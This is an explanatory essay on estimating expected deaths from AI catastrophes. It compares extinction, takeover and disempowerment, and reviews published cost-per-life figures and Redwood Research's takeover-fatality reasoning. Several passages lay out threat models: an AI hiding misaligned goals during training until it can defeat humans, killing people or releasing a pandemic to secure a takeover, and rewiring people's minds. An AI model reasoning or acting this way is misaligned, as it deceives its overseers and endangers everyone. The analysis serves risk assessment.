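# Counting deaths from AI catastrophes that do not kill everyone

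## What a lives-saved estimate multiplies together

Researchers and grantmakers spend money to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a global disaster. One way to judge that spending, also used for vaccines and mosquito nets, is to estimate how many deaths it prevents and divide the cost by that number. Many of the best-known arguments for the work rely on the enormous number of people who might live in future centuries. Other arguments count only people who are alive now, or who will be alive when disaster strikes, so their estimates depend heavily on how many people the disaster would kill. Writers have often used the whole world population, about eight billion, as the death toll, while taking their probabilities from forecasts that also cover disasters with survivors, including some in which nobody dies.

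### Four kinds of disaster

*Extinction* means that every human dies. A virus that killed billions but spared one valley would not cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a claim about extinction needs much more explanation than a claim about mass death. People live scattered across the planet and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors.

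An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world dictatorship that can never be overthrown, which need not involve mass killing. A world war fought with conventional weapons does not meet the definition, since humanity could eventually recover from it.

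Everyone alive could also die without an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that human extinction need not be one, because AI might replace humanity and then create great numbers of beings with good lives.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems that humans do not control seize effectively all power. If the systems that run the world's armies, data centers and power grids stopped taking orders while people went on living in their towns, that would be a takeover with no deaths so far. This definition follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It excludes cases where AI systems gain power through deals with humans that they largely honor.

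*Disempowerment* means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not anything kills them. A takeover is one route to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route with no seizure of power, in which firms and governments hand over one task after another because machines do it better or more cheaply. States come to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens. People might stay comfortable throughout and still have money to spend and elections to vote in, but neither their spending nor their votes would change anything important. The paper also describes a harsher version in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Sienicki and Sienicki add that relying on machines is not yet disempowerment while people still have some realistic way to take the decisions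 back, which keeps ordinary automation outside the definition.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is, because a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while survivors might rebuild even after extraordinary mortality. A lives-saved estimate needs a death toll, and knowing that an event is existential, or that it is a takeover, does not provide one.

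### The formula

The calculation has three inputs for each possible outcome:

**Expected deaths = sum over outcomes of (probability × mortality share × number of people who count at that date)**

In symbols, D = Σ pᵢ × mᵢ × Nᵢ, where i runs through the outcomes on the list. "Expected" means a statistical average over the possibilities. A 10% chance of a million deaths comes to 100,000 expected deaths, although no outcome on the list has 100,000 deaths.

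A catastrophe's *mortality share* is the fraction of people alive at the time whom it kills. Extinction by killing has a share of 1. An *outcome mixture* is a list of possible catastrophes, each with a probability and a mortality share.

The number of people who count depends on the date of the catastrophe and on a moral choice. An estimate can include everybody alive when the catastrophe happens, which is the world population that year, or only *today's cohort*, the people alive now. The second number is today's population multiplied by *cohort survival*, the fraction of those people who would still be alive at that date if no catastrophe came first. Philosophers disagree about which of these groups, if either, is the right one to count.

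The outcomes on the list must not overlap. Civilization could collapse and humans could lose control in the same future, so adding the probabilities of those two disasters would count that future twice. To avoid this, each entry should describe a complete outcome, such as "A pandemic kills a third of humanity, and AI systems then hold power permanently," which has a mortality share of one third.

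When every entry counts the same number of people, the sum simplifies to the total probability times the average share of people who die times the number of people. The average weights each outcome by its probability. For example, Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that about 35% of people would die in the other 75% of cases. The average share is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly one half.

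An example with invented numbers shows how much the mortality share can matter. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the estimate counts eight billion people. If every catastrophe kills everyone, expected deaths are 0.10 × 1 × 8 billion, or 800 million. Now suppose the same 10% is split among three outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Mortality share | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
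| Extinction | 2% | 1 | 160 million |
| Takeover in which half of humanity dies | 4% | 0.5 | 160 million |
| Disempowerment in which nobody dies | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10% | 0.4 (average) | 320 million |

The toll falls by a factor of 2.5 without any greater optimism about AI. The result is also quite sensitive to the middle row, where the evidence is likely to be thin. Expected deaths drop to 192 million if takeover kills a tenth of humanity instead of half, and rise to 448 million if it kills nine tenths.

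### Cost per life saved, and life-years

*Cost per life saved* is the cost of a program divided by the number of deaths it prevents, which is hard to estimate. GiveWell (2017), which evaluates charities, illustrates the difficulty with a passage from Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. A charity had advertised that a $10 mosquito net saves a life, though most children who receive a net would have survived without one. The economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated that a hundred nets save one child a year and that a net lasts about five years, so $1,000 of nets saves five children, at $200 each. That figure is still too low, since some families never hang the net. Using 2021 figures, GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500.

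Counting every AI catastrophe averted as eight billion lives saved is like counting every bed net delivered as a child saved. The number of deaths each catastrophe would cause has to be estimated separately.

The expected number of deaths a program prevents depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a $16 billion program lowers the invented 10% risk to 9.9%. If all of that risk is extinction, the program prevents 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, expected deaths, at $2,000 per life. If the risk is the mixture in the table and the program lowers the probability of all three outcomes in proportion, it prevents 3.2 million expected deaths, at $5,000 per life. The program looks clearly better than GiveWell's top charities at $2,000 per life, but falls within their range at $5,000.

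The proportional shrinking is an assumption, and it can make a program look better or worse than it is. If the entire tenth of a percentage point comes out of the extinction row, the cost goes back to $2,000 per life, even though the mixture hasn't changed. If it all comes out of the disempowerment row, the program prevents no deaths and there is no cost per life to report, though the program may still have done something very valuable that a count of deaths doesn't measure.

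Some analysts prefer to count *life-years lost*, the years that victims would otherwise have lived, and GiveWell also refers to cost per life or per life-year. This matters most when the victims being compared differ in age. A small child saved from malaria might gain sixty years, while a disaster that struck all ages alike might take forty years from its average victim. At the same cost per life saved, mosquito nets would then save 50% more life-years per dollar than preventing the disaster. A later catastrophe also takes fewer life-years from today's cohort, because many of its members will already have died of other causes and the rest will have fewer years left. A person who is 30 now and would live to 80 loses fifty years in a catastrophe this year but only twenty in one three decades from now.

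Both measures leave out one kind of extinction. If a disaster left everyone alive but unable to have children, humanity would end within about a century, yet no living person would necessarily lose even a year of life, leaving aside the hardships of old age with no young people to help. A reader who thinks this would be a terrible outcome values something besides the lives of people who already exist.

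### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the same divide by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction.

In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only present lives count, the loss in going from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the loss in going from the 99% war to extinction.

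Parfit expected most people to agree with that ranking, and they seem to. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public about a version in which 80% of people die instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American one thought that more was lost between 80% and 100% than between no catastrophe and 80%. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when participants were reminded that survivors could go on to a long future. When the disaster sterilized people instead of killing them, the shares were 47% and 29%, though the American rise could be chance. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what would have come later.

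Parfit thought the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people was smaller than the difference between that war and extinction, which he called "very much greater". Civilization began a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so extinction may prevent nearly all of human history. Parfit noted that people with different values could agree on this. Classical utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of happiness, would object to the loss of all the happy lives that could have followed. Others care little about that sum but would regret losing the science, the art and the progress toward a just world that later centuries might have produced.

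The comparison becomes more lopsided as one counts more future people. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Holden Karnofsky lists some possible values for preventing extinction: 8 billion lives if only people alive today count, 80 billion over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion on one estimate of everyone who could ever be born. The 7.92 billion deaths in the 99% war are about one 79-millionth of that last figure.

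This rests on the empirical premise that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use the name Recovery for the premise that any loss of population short of extinction is temporary. They compare disasters by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction the ratio is exactly 1, because 100% of both are lost. Under Recovery, a 99% war kills nearly everyone alive but eliminates only a tiny share of all present and future lives, so its ratio is close to zero.

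Alexandrie and Eden doubt that Recovery is safe to assume. It holds in the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit population. It does not follow from a model in which social norms fix family size, nor from the Barro-Becker model, the standard tool for studying how economic conditions affect fertility. If a disaster destroys people and productive capital in equal proportion, the standard economic models predict that population will stay lower by that proportion permanently. A war that killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its factories would then halve every later generation too, so even someone reasoning about the far future couldn't dismiss it as a temporary setback.

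Still, if we grant Recovery, someone who cares mainly about the far future has little use for partial death tolls. They need the probability of existential catastrophe, which can reasonably include both extinction and a permanent takeover with billions of survivors, since either could forfeit most of the future. Redwood Research makes a similar point about its own estimates, saying that on typical worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people shouldn't change anyone's actions much. The difference matters more to someone who counts only present lives, because expected deaths from takeover are 3.6 times as high at 90% as at 25%, and the cost of preventing each death differs by the same factor.

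## Published estimates and the death toll each one assumes

Any estimate of the lives saved by AI safety work assumes a death toll, even if its author never discusses one. Usually the assumed toll is everyone. Some published estimates correctly pair this toll with the probability that everyone dies, but others pair it with the broader probability of existential catastrophe.

### Estimates that start from extinction

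Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, examined how much of the case for preventing extinction remains on a person-affecting view. On such a view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so it harms nobody to prevent happy lives from starting. The case then rests on the harm to people who already exist, and Lewis tried to estimate the cost of avoiding that harm.

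Lewis assumes a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Lewis calls this estimate naive because people who have reached 38 can expect to live somewhat past 70.5. Lewis also assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 per year, and a program that costs $1 billion a year and reduces that year's risk by a relative 1%.

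On those inputs, a year of the program lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. That saves an expected 247,000 life-years, a millionth of the 247 billion at stake, for about $4,000 each. Lewis reports a slightly larger reduction in risk, 1.3 in a million, and 330,000 life-years saved, which works out to $3,000 each. But the headline result is a mean of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

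The gap between $3,000 and $9,200 probably comes from the averaging. Lewis used ranges for the inputs instead of single numbers, and the cases where the program barely works raise the average cost per life-year. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 60,000 or 600,000 life-years. On average it saves 330,000, at about $3,000 per life-year. But the cost per life-year is $16,700 in the first case and $1,700 in the second, which averages to $9,200. The lower figure is the right one for estimating how many life-years a budget can be expected to save.

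At 32.5 years of remaining life per person, $3,000 per life-year is about $100,000 per life saved, and $9,200 per life-year is about $300,000. GiveWell's top charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, preventing extinction was unlikely to be the most cost-effective use of money, though it compared well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

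A reader's comment under *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a far lower cost per death prevented. The reader imagined somebody who sees a 1 in 10 risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years and thinks an extra $1 billion of safety research would cut that risk by 1%. The research would then prevent 0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 8 million, expected deaths, at $125 each. The reader added that they were "probably not quite as optimistic as this".

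That is roughly a thousand times cheaper than the $100,000 or so implied by Lewis's inputs, and almost none of the difference comes from the death toll. The reader's estimate assumes a risk ten times as high. It also assumes about a hundred times less spending, because Lewis assumes $1 billion a year for a century to get the same 1% cut, while the reader assumes a single payment. Both estimates multiply a probability of extinction by the number of people extinction would kill, so the probability and the death toll refer to the same event.

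These estimates leave out every disaster that stops short of extinction. Another reader of Lewis's article pointed out that work against an engineered pathogen capable of ending humanity would also prevent attacks that kill a hundred million people, which are much more likely. The reader thought that counting these attacks might make the work ten times as valuable. If that is right, an estimate based on extinction alone understates how many lives the work saves.

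### Existential risk multiplied by eight billion

An earlier model, which its co-author described in the same discussion, counted every existential catastrophe as the death of everyone. It assumed a 7% chance of existential catastrophe by 2050, a population of 9.8 billion, and a loss of 25 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, marked down for ill health) per person, which puts 245 billion quality-adjusted years at stake. If £5 billion of research lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would save 2.45 billion of those years, at about £2 each. In hindsight, the co-author thought £2 was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, because researchers cost more than the model allowed and the risk was smaller, but did not mention the assumption that everyone would die.

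A later informal calculation, made for people choosing between causes, arrives at $375 per life. Its cost figure goes back to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, which had estimated that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Over an assumed 30 years that is $3 billion. The risk is the 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century given by the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), and the population is eight billion:

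**$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.10) = $375**

Here the 1% is a relative cut, from 10% to 9.9%. If 80,000 Hours had meant a full percentage point, the cost would be $37.50.

This calculation differs from the $125 one only in the price of the research and the meaning of the 10%. The reader who arrived at $125 specified that AI kills everyone, which Ord did not. *The Precipice* describes an AI system that copies itself across the internet, acquires money and human helpers, and ends up in control of the world. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the passage in which Ord then writes that "such an outcome needn't involve the extinction of humanity". Ord adds that it could still easily be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently given up control over its future. Ord also mentions a scenario in which people gradually hand more power to AI systems. Neither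 scenario implies a particular number of deaths.

Ord's supporting evidence covers an equally broad range of outcomes. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from his book, cites a 2016 survey in which half of the leading AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5% probability to a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since extinction is given as an example, a researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking partly of a future in which people survive but live in misery.

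This mistake is easy to make. The philosopher William MacAskill caught a fellow specialist treating 20 percentage points of near-term existential risk as an 80% chance of survival.

The comparison that produced the $375 figure pairs the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI with the death toll of extinction, but for nuclear war it uses a 40% chance of war this century and a separate estimate that such a war would kill about five billion people. It assumes that $25 billion would cut the risk of nuclear war by 1%, which comes to $1,250 per life.

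Another informal estimate puts the missing step back in. It asks whether a donor with $500 million would save more lives through GiveWell's top charities or by roughly doubling what Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had spent on AI safety up to that point. At $5,000 per life the charities would save 100,000 people. The AI side multiplies four guesses:

- an 80% chance that human-level AI arrives within our lifetime
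- a 5% chance of existential catastrophe if it does
- a 10% chance that an existential catastrophe means human extinction
- 1% as the share of the problem that the foundation's spending had solved, and that a second round would solve again

The product is 0.00004. Multiplied by eight billion people it gives 320,000 expected deaths prevented, at about $1,560 each, which is 3.2 times what GiveWell's charities would achieve. (The estimate as published says four times. Its own inputs give 3.2.)

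Without the third guess, the same donation would prevent 3.2 million deaths at $156 each, 32 times as many as the charities would. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one judgment about what existential catastrophes are like. With it, the donation is somewhat better than mosquito nets, if you trust the guesses, and without it, far better. Applying the same 10% to the $375 estimate would raise the cost to $3,750 per death prevented, which is within the range for GiveWell's top charities.

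But the 10% factor overcorrects, because it assumes that nobody dies in the other nine tenths of existential catastrophes. Anyone who thinks extinction is a small part of existential risk also needs to estimate the deaths in the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that existential catastrophes short of extinction kill a fifth of humanity on average. The average mortality share is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28, and the AI donation would prevent about nine times as many deaths as the charities.

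### A floor of five billion deaths

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing one, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

Shulman and Thornley start from three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If that risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills at least five billion would kill at least five in nine. Multiplying 5/9 by 1.85% gives 1.03%. After a small deduction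 for Americans who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these disasters within ten years, which they put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

For this to work, each of the three inputs has to be the probability of an event that kills five billion people.

For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 5% estimate of the risk of a full-scale war and assume that any such war would kill at least five billion people. They don't use his 0.1% estimate of existential risk from nuclear war because humanity could recover from a war that killed billions, so most such wars would not be existential catastrophes. They base the assumed death toll partly on researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people in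 expectation. That average is compatible with many wars that kill far fewer, and Shulman personally expects a lower toll, though still in the billions.

For pandemics, they use Ord's 3% figure for existential risk, which they say is too low for their purpose because a pandemic could kill billions without being existential.

The AI input is also Ord's figure for existential risk, the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Here the difference between existential and deadly can go the other way, since an AI takeover may be existential without killing five billion people, or anyone. Shulman and Thornley don't discuss this. They support the 10% with two other forecasts that are equally broad. One is a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or of "permanent and severe disempowerment".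 The other is from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises to reach about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith later raised this to more than 10%. His last two premises are that AI systems disempower all of humanity and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe, and neither requires the systems to kill people.

The chapter sketches how an AI catastrophe might come about. A system with the wrong goals could behave well during training and hide those goals until AI systems are strong enough to defeat any human response. This is an argument that AI could take over, and it doesn't cover what happens to people afterwards. Shulman and Thornley say that their risk estimates need not be very accurate, because it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. This is a fair defense of their policy conclusion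 but a much weaker defense of the 1% figure.

If half of Ord's AI catastrophes kill five billion people and the other half kill nobody, the AI input falls to 5%. The century total is then 12.5%, and an American's risk over the decade is 0.73%. If no AI catastrophe kills five billion, the total is just under 8% and the personal risk is 0.45%. So somewhat more than half of the 1% depends on an assumption about AI, and the chapter contains no argument for it. Even 0.45% would be over four times the risk of dying in a car accident.

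Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. Their cost-benefit calculation assumes that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and does not use the 17%. That reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, a range based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. After discounting at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, more than the cost. The package would still break even if each disaster it prevented killed about 3.1 billion people. If it lowered the chance by 0.5 points, which is their best guess, the break-even death toll would be 620 million.

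AI also accounts for little of the cost. Of about $320 billion in itemized costs, most is for pandemic defenses and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. At a value of $7 million per American life, that $10 billion would pay for itself even if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills five billion people by less than two thousandths of a percentage point.

Matching the cost-effectiveness of mosquito nets is much harder than passing the government's test. If deaths in every country are counted, the whole package prevents at least five million expected deaths for $400 billion, which is at most $80,000 per life. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the cost is at most $16,000 per life. The AI money alone would have to lower the chance of a five-billion-death disaster by 0.04 points to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000. That is about 26 times the reduction the government's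 test requires. An error in the death toll could therefore easily change where a donor should give, even if it makes no difference to an American budget office.

### Extinction as a risk of dying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should give up to make AI safer. He does not calculate a cost per life. He draws a comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in lost economic activity to fight it.

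In the model, a typical person lives through a period of about ten years. At the end of it an AI catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Money spent on safety during the period lowers the chance of catastrophe but leaves less to consume, so the best amount is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly the dollar of consumption it replaces. That gives

**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

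where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending is η: if a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.2% of itself, η is 0.2.

US agencies value a life at around $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With a 1% risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So a country should spend a little under 2% of its income.

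That is a rough lower bound. In the full model, Jones keeps the 1% risk and assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that reducible portion. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the simulations. These estimates place no value on future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

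The mortality share is 1 throughout, meaning that everyone dies. That is also true of the two worst cases Jones described to Gilson, a supervirus in the wrong hands and a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity. As evidence that the risk is real, the paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The question in an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, which Shulman and Thornley cite, covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

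Jones's baseline uses a 1% risk of death instead of those medians. A 5% risk of existential catastrophe would produce that figure if the catastrophe killed one fifth of people, so the baseline is consistent with most people surviving, whether or not Jones intended that. An alternative set of simulations, in which the risk ranges from 0 to 10%, allows for far fewer survivors. The average risk there is 5%, the same as the lower survey median, and the average recommendation is 20.7% of GDP.

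The recommendation does not shrink in step with the death toll, either. When Jones halves the risk to 0.5%, the best spending falls from 15.8% to 8.3%, which is roughly proportional. Lower down it falls off a cliff. Solving the model with the other baseline values unchanged shows that the best amount reaches zero when the risk of dying is about 0.24%, because below that point even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs in consumption. Suppose, then, that the 1% is the chance of a catastrophe and that the catastrophe kills a fifth of humanity. Each person's risk of dying is 0.2%, and the model recommends spending nothing. (It puts no value on what the survivors lose, which could be a great deal.)

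### The case for eight billion

One argument for keeping the assumed death toll at eight billion is that a hostile AI system would kill approximately everyone and a contained one approximately no one, whereas a famine or a pandemic kills some fraction of the world.

Even if this argument correctly rules out intermediate tolls, the average toll isn't necessarily eight billion. The average depends on how often existential catastrophes kill everyone and how often they kill nobody, which the argument doesn't establish. If half kill everyone and half kill nobody, the average is four billion. If one in ten kills everyone, the average is 800 million, which is what the estimate with the 10% factor assumes.

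It does help with a different worry, which is that some projects reduce existential risk without saving many people who are alive now. Refuges are the clearest example. Shulman and Thornley note that a well-stocked bunker would save at most a small portion of the current population, but the people inside might rebuild civilization. Multiplying the bunker's effect on existential risk by eight billion would therefore greatly overstate how many living people it saves. Preventing an AI system from going wrong, by contrast, protects everyone the system would have killed.

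Someone might also believe that a misaligned AI that took over would kill everyone. For that person, the probabilities of takeover and extinction are nearly the same, and eight billion is the right death toll for a takeover. They then have to use their own probability, as in the $125 estimate, and not Ord's 10%, because Ord thinks humanity might well survive.

A more practical defense is that the other inputs are so uncertain that the death toll hardly matters. This defense has considerable merit. Nobody has good evidence on how much $1 billion of research lowers the risk, and the gap between $100,000 and $125 per life came from differences in the assumed risk and cost. At face value, the $375 estimate is also about 12 times better than a charity that saves a life for $4,500, so it would remain better as long as the average AI catastrophe killed more than roughly 670 million people.

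The assumed mortality share of 1 is still worth correcting, because it can only be too high, whereas a guess about the value of research can be wrong in either direction. Correcting it could also change the ranking. If the research is five times less effective than assumed, its lead over mosquito nets shrinks from a factor of 12 to 2.4, and a mortality share below about 40% would then put the nets ahead.

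Finally, existential risk leaves out some deaths, as well as including catastrophes that some people survive. An AI disaster that killed three billion people and from which humanity recovered would not be part of Ord's 10%, but its victims belong in a count of expected deaths. These missing deaths might in principle offset the overcount of survivors as dead, but there would have to be a lot of them. If existential catastrophes kill half of humanity on average, multiplying 10% by eight billion overstates the expected deaths from them by 400 million. Offsetting that would take something like a further 10% chance of a recoverable AI disaster that kills half the world.

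| Estimate | Probability used | What the probability covers | Deaths assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 1% per century | Human extinction from any cause | 7.6 billion |
| The $125 estimate | 10% in 50 years | AI killing everyone | 8 billion |
| The $375 estimate | 10% per century | Existential catastrophe from AI, with or without survivors | 8 billion |
| The estimate with a 10% extinction factor | 0.4% in our lifetime (80% × 5% × 10%) | Human extinction from AI | 8 billion, and none in other existential catastrophes |
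| Shulman and Thornley | 17% per century (AI 10%, nuclear war 5%, pandemics 3%, allowing for overlap) | Existential catastrophe for AI and pandemics, full-scale war for nuclear weapons | At least 5 billion |
| Jones | 1% over about ten years | Human extinction from AI | Everyone |

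## Takeover by misaligned AI that leaves survivors

Ord's 10% includes AI takeovers that humanity survives, so converting it to a death count requires an estimate of how many people a takeover would kill. Published guesses range from about half of humanity to nearly all of it. They concern *misaligned* AI, whose goals depart badly from what its developers intended. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so these figures are all judgments, but some forecasters have explained enough of their reasoning to show which premises matter.

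### Three ways a takeover could kill people

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed explanation of his figures in his 2025 estimates for Redwood Research, though he calls the work low-effort and very speculative. He separates deaths during the takeover, deaths from the industrial expansion that follows, and deaths that occur because AI systems' goals include killing people.

Killing people during the takeover might help the AI win. A system only slightly stronger than humanity would be vulnerable to missile strikes, sabotage and rival AI systems, and a pandemic would kill most of the people who could organize resistance. A much stronger system could win without killing anybody. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill almost nobody or most people, and that weaker systems would probably kill more. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue systems there are, the more likely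 it is that one of them would gain from mass death.

Greenblatt points out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because restraint is the plotters' best strategy. Readers of Redwood Research's notes objected that plotters want a population to rule, which an AI would not need. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need few of their citizens. Another reader answered that such rulers still need foreign buyers, who might impose sanctions after a massacre. Greenblatt has a better argument about timing, which is that in *AI 2027*, a detailed takeover scenario, mass killing early on would have risked a stronger human response, and by the end the AI systems had so much power that killing people barely improved their position.

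Industrial expansion could kill people even if the AI systems driving it were not hostile. With full control, these systems might build factories, power plants and computers far faster than any human economy has. The byproducts could boil the oceans, or the systems could strip the biosphere for energy and materials.

An AI might also kill or remake people to satisfy a preference about humans in particular, which it could have acquired because its training data is full of them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, since he expects an AI that reflected on its goals to settle on goals less specific than the fate of the humans now alive.

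### Why a very small motive might be enough

Greenblatt expects that industrial expansion would kill everyone if an AI with total power had no reason at all to keep people alive. But sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Since most of the resources an AI could eventually reach lie far beyond Earth, he estimates that the delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of them.

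Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI would give up a millionth of everything it could ever obtain to keep humanity alive. If sparing people during its expansion means giving up only a billionth, the AI spares them. Now suppose that releasing a pandemic would raise its chance of a successful takeover from 98% to 99%. The extra percentage point is worth a hundredth of everything, ten thousand times what the AI would give up for human survival, so it releases the pandemic. Such a weak motive to keep people alive would also do little to restrain an AI that actively wanted them dead.

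Survival could still be grim. An AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources.

A misaligned AI could keep humans alive because of its own preferences or somebody else's. Aliens that the AI met later might reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also considers *acausal trade*, in which two parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

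An AI with a small motive to spare humans might still fail to do so. An impatient AI might see a month's delay as a major loss. Several AI systems racing one another for resources might each lose too much by slowing down. Or an AI might never get around to sparing humans, much as human organizations neglect easy tasks they care about only mildly.

### How the estimate reaches one half

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive fails anyway at about 20%. The chance that a motive exists and works is then 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one for which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources, and this would overcome most of the obstacles. He therefore lowers the failure rate to 15%, which raises the 68% to 72%. Some AIs may not aim for fast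 industrial expansion, which improves the odds slightly more. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The expected toll from expansion is about 30% of humanity. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, cases where most people die but some survive contribute about 7, and cases with fewer deaths contribute another 7 or so.

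| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is therefore about 22%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%.

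He then says that about 35% of people die in the cases that don't end in extinction. He doesn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. In these cases, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover itself kills about 21%, and the AI's wish to kill might add 3%. The share who survive all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so about 36% die. Averaging this with the extinction cases gives his overall figure of roughly one half.

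About half of those expected deaths occur in takeovers that humanity survives, so a calculation limited to extinction would miss them.

Greenblatt's definition of death also includes changing someone without their informed consent in a way that they would consider about as bad as dying or that turns them into an extremely different person. An AI that rewired everyone's brains to make them approve of it would count as having killed them. Copying a person's mind into a computer against their will also counts, unless they would accept the result on reflection. A malaria charity counts only ordinary deaths, so its figures are not quite comparable with Greenblatt's, although Greenblatt regards the brain-rewiring cases as unlikely.

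He defines extinction as a takeover causing every human to be dead within 300 years. That could include a takeover after which everyone now alive dies of old age and has no descendants. But his calculation counts everyone now alive as killed by the takeover in every extinction, which may raise the estimate slightly.

In later comments under Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If the extinction figure refers to expansion alone, the same arithmetic gives an expected toll of about 57%.

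### Christiano's estimates in 2023 and 2026

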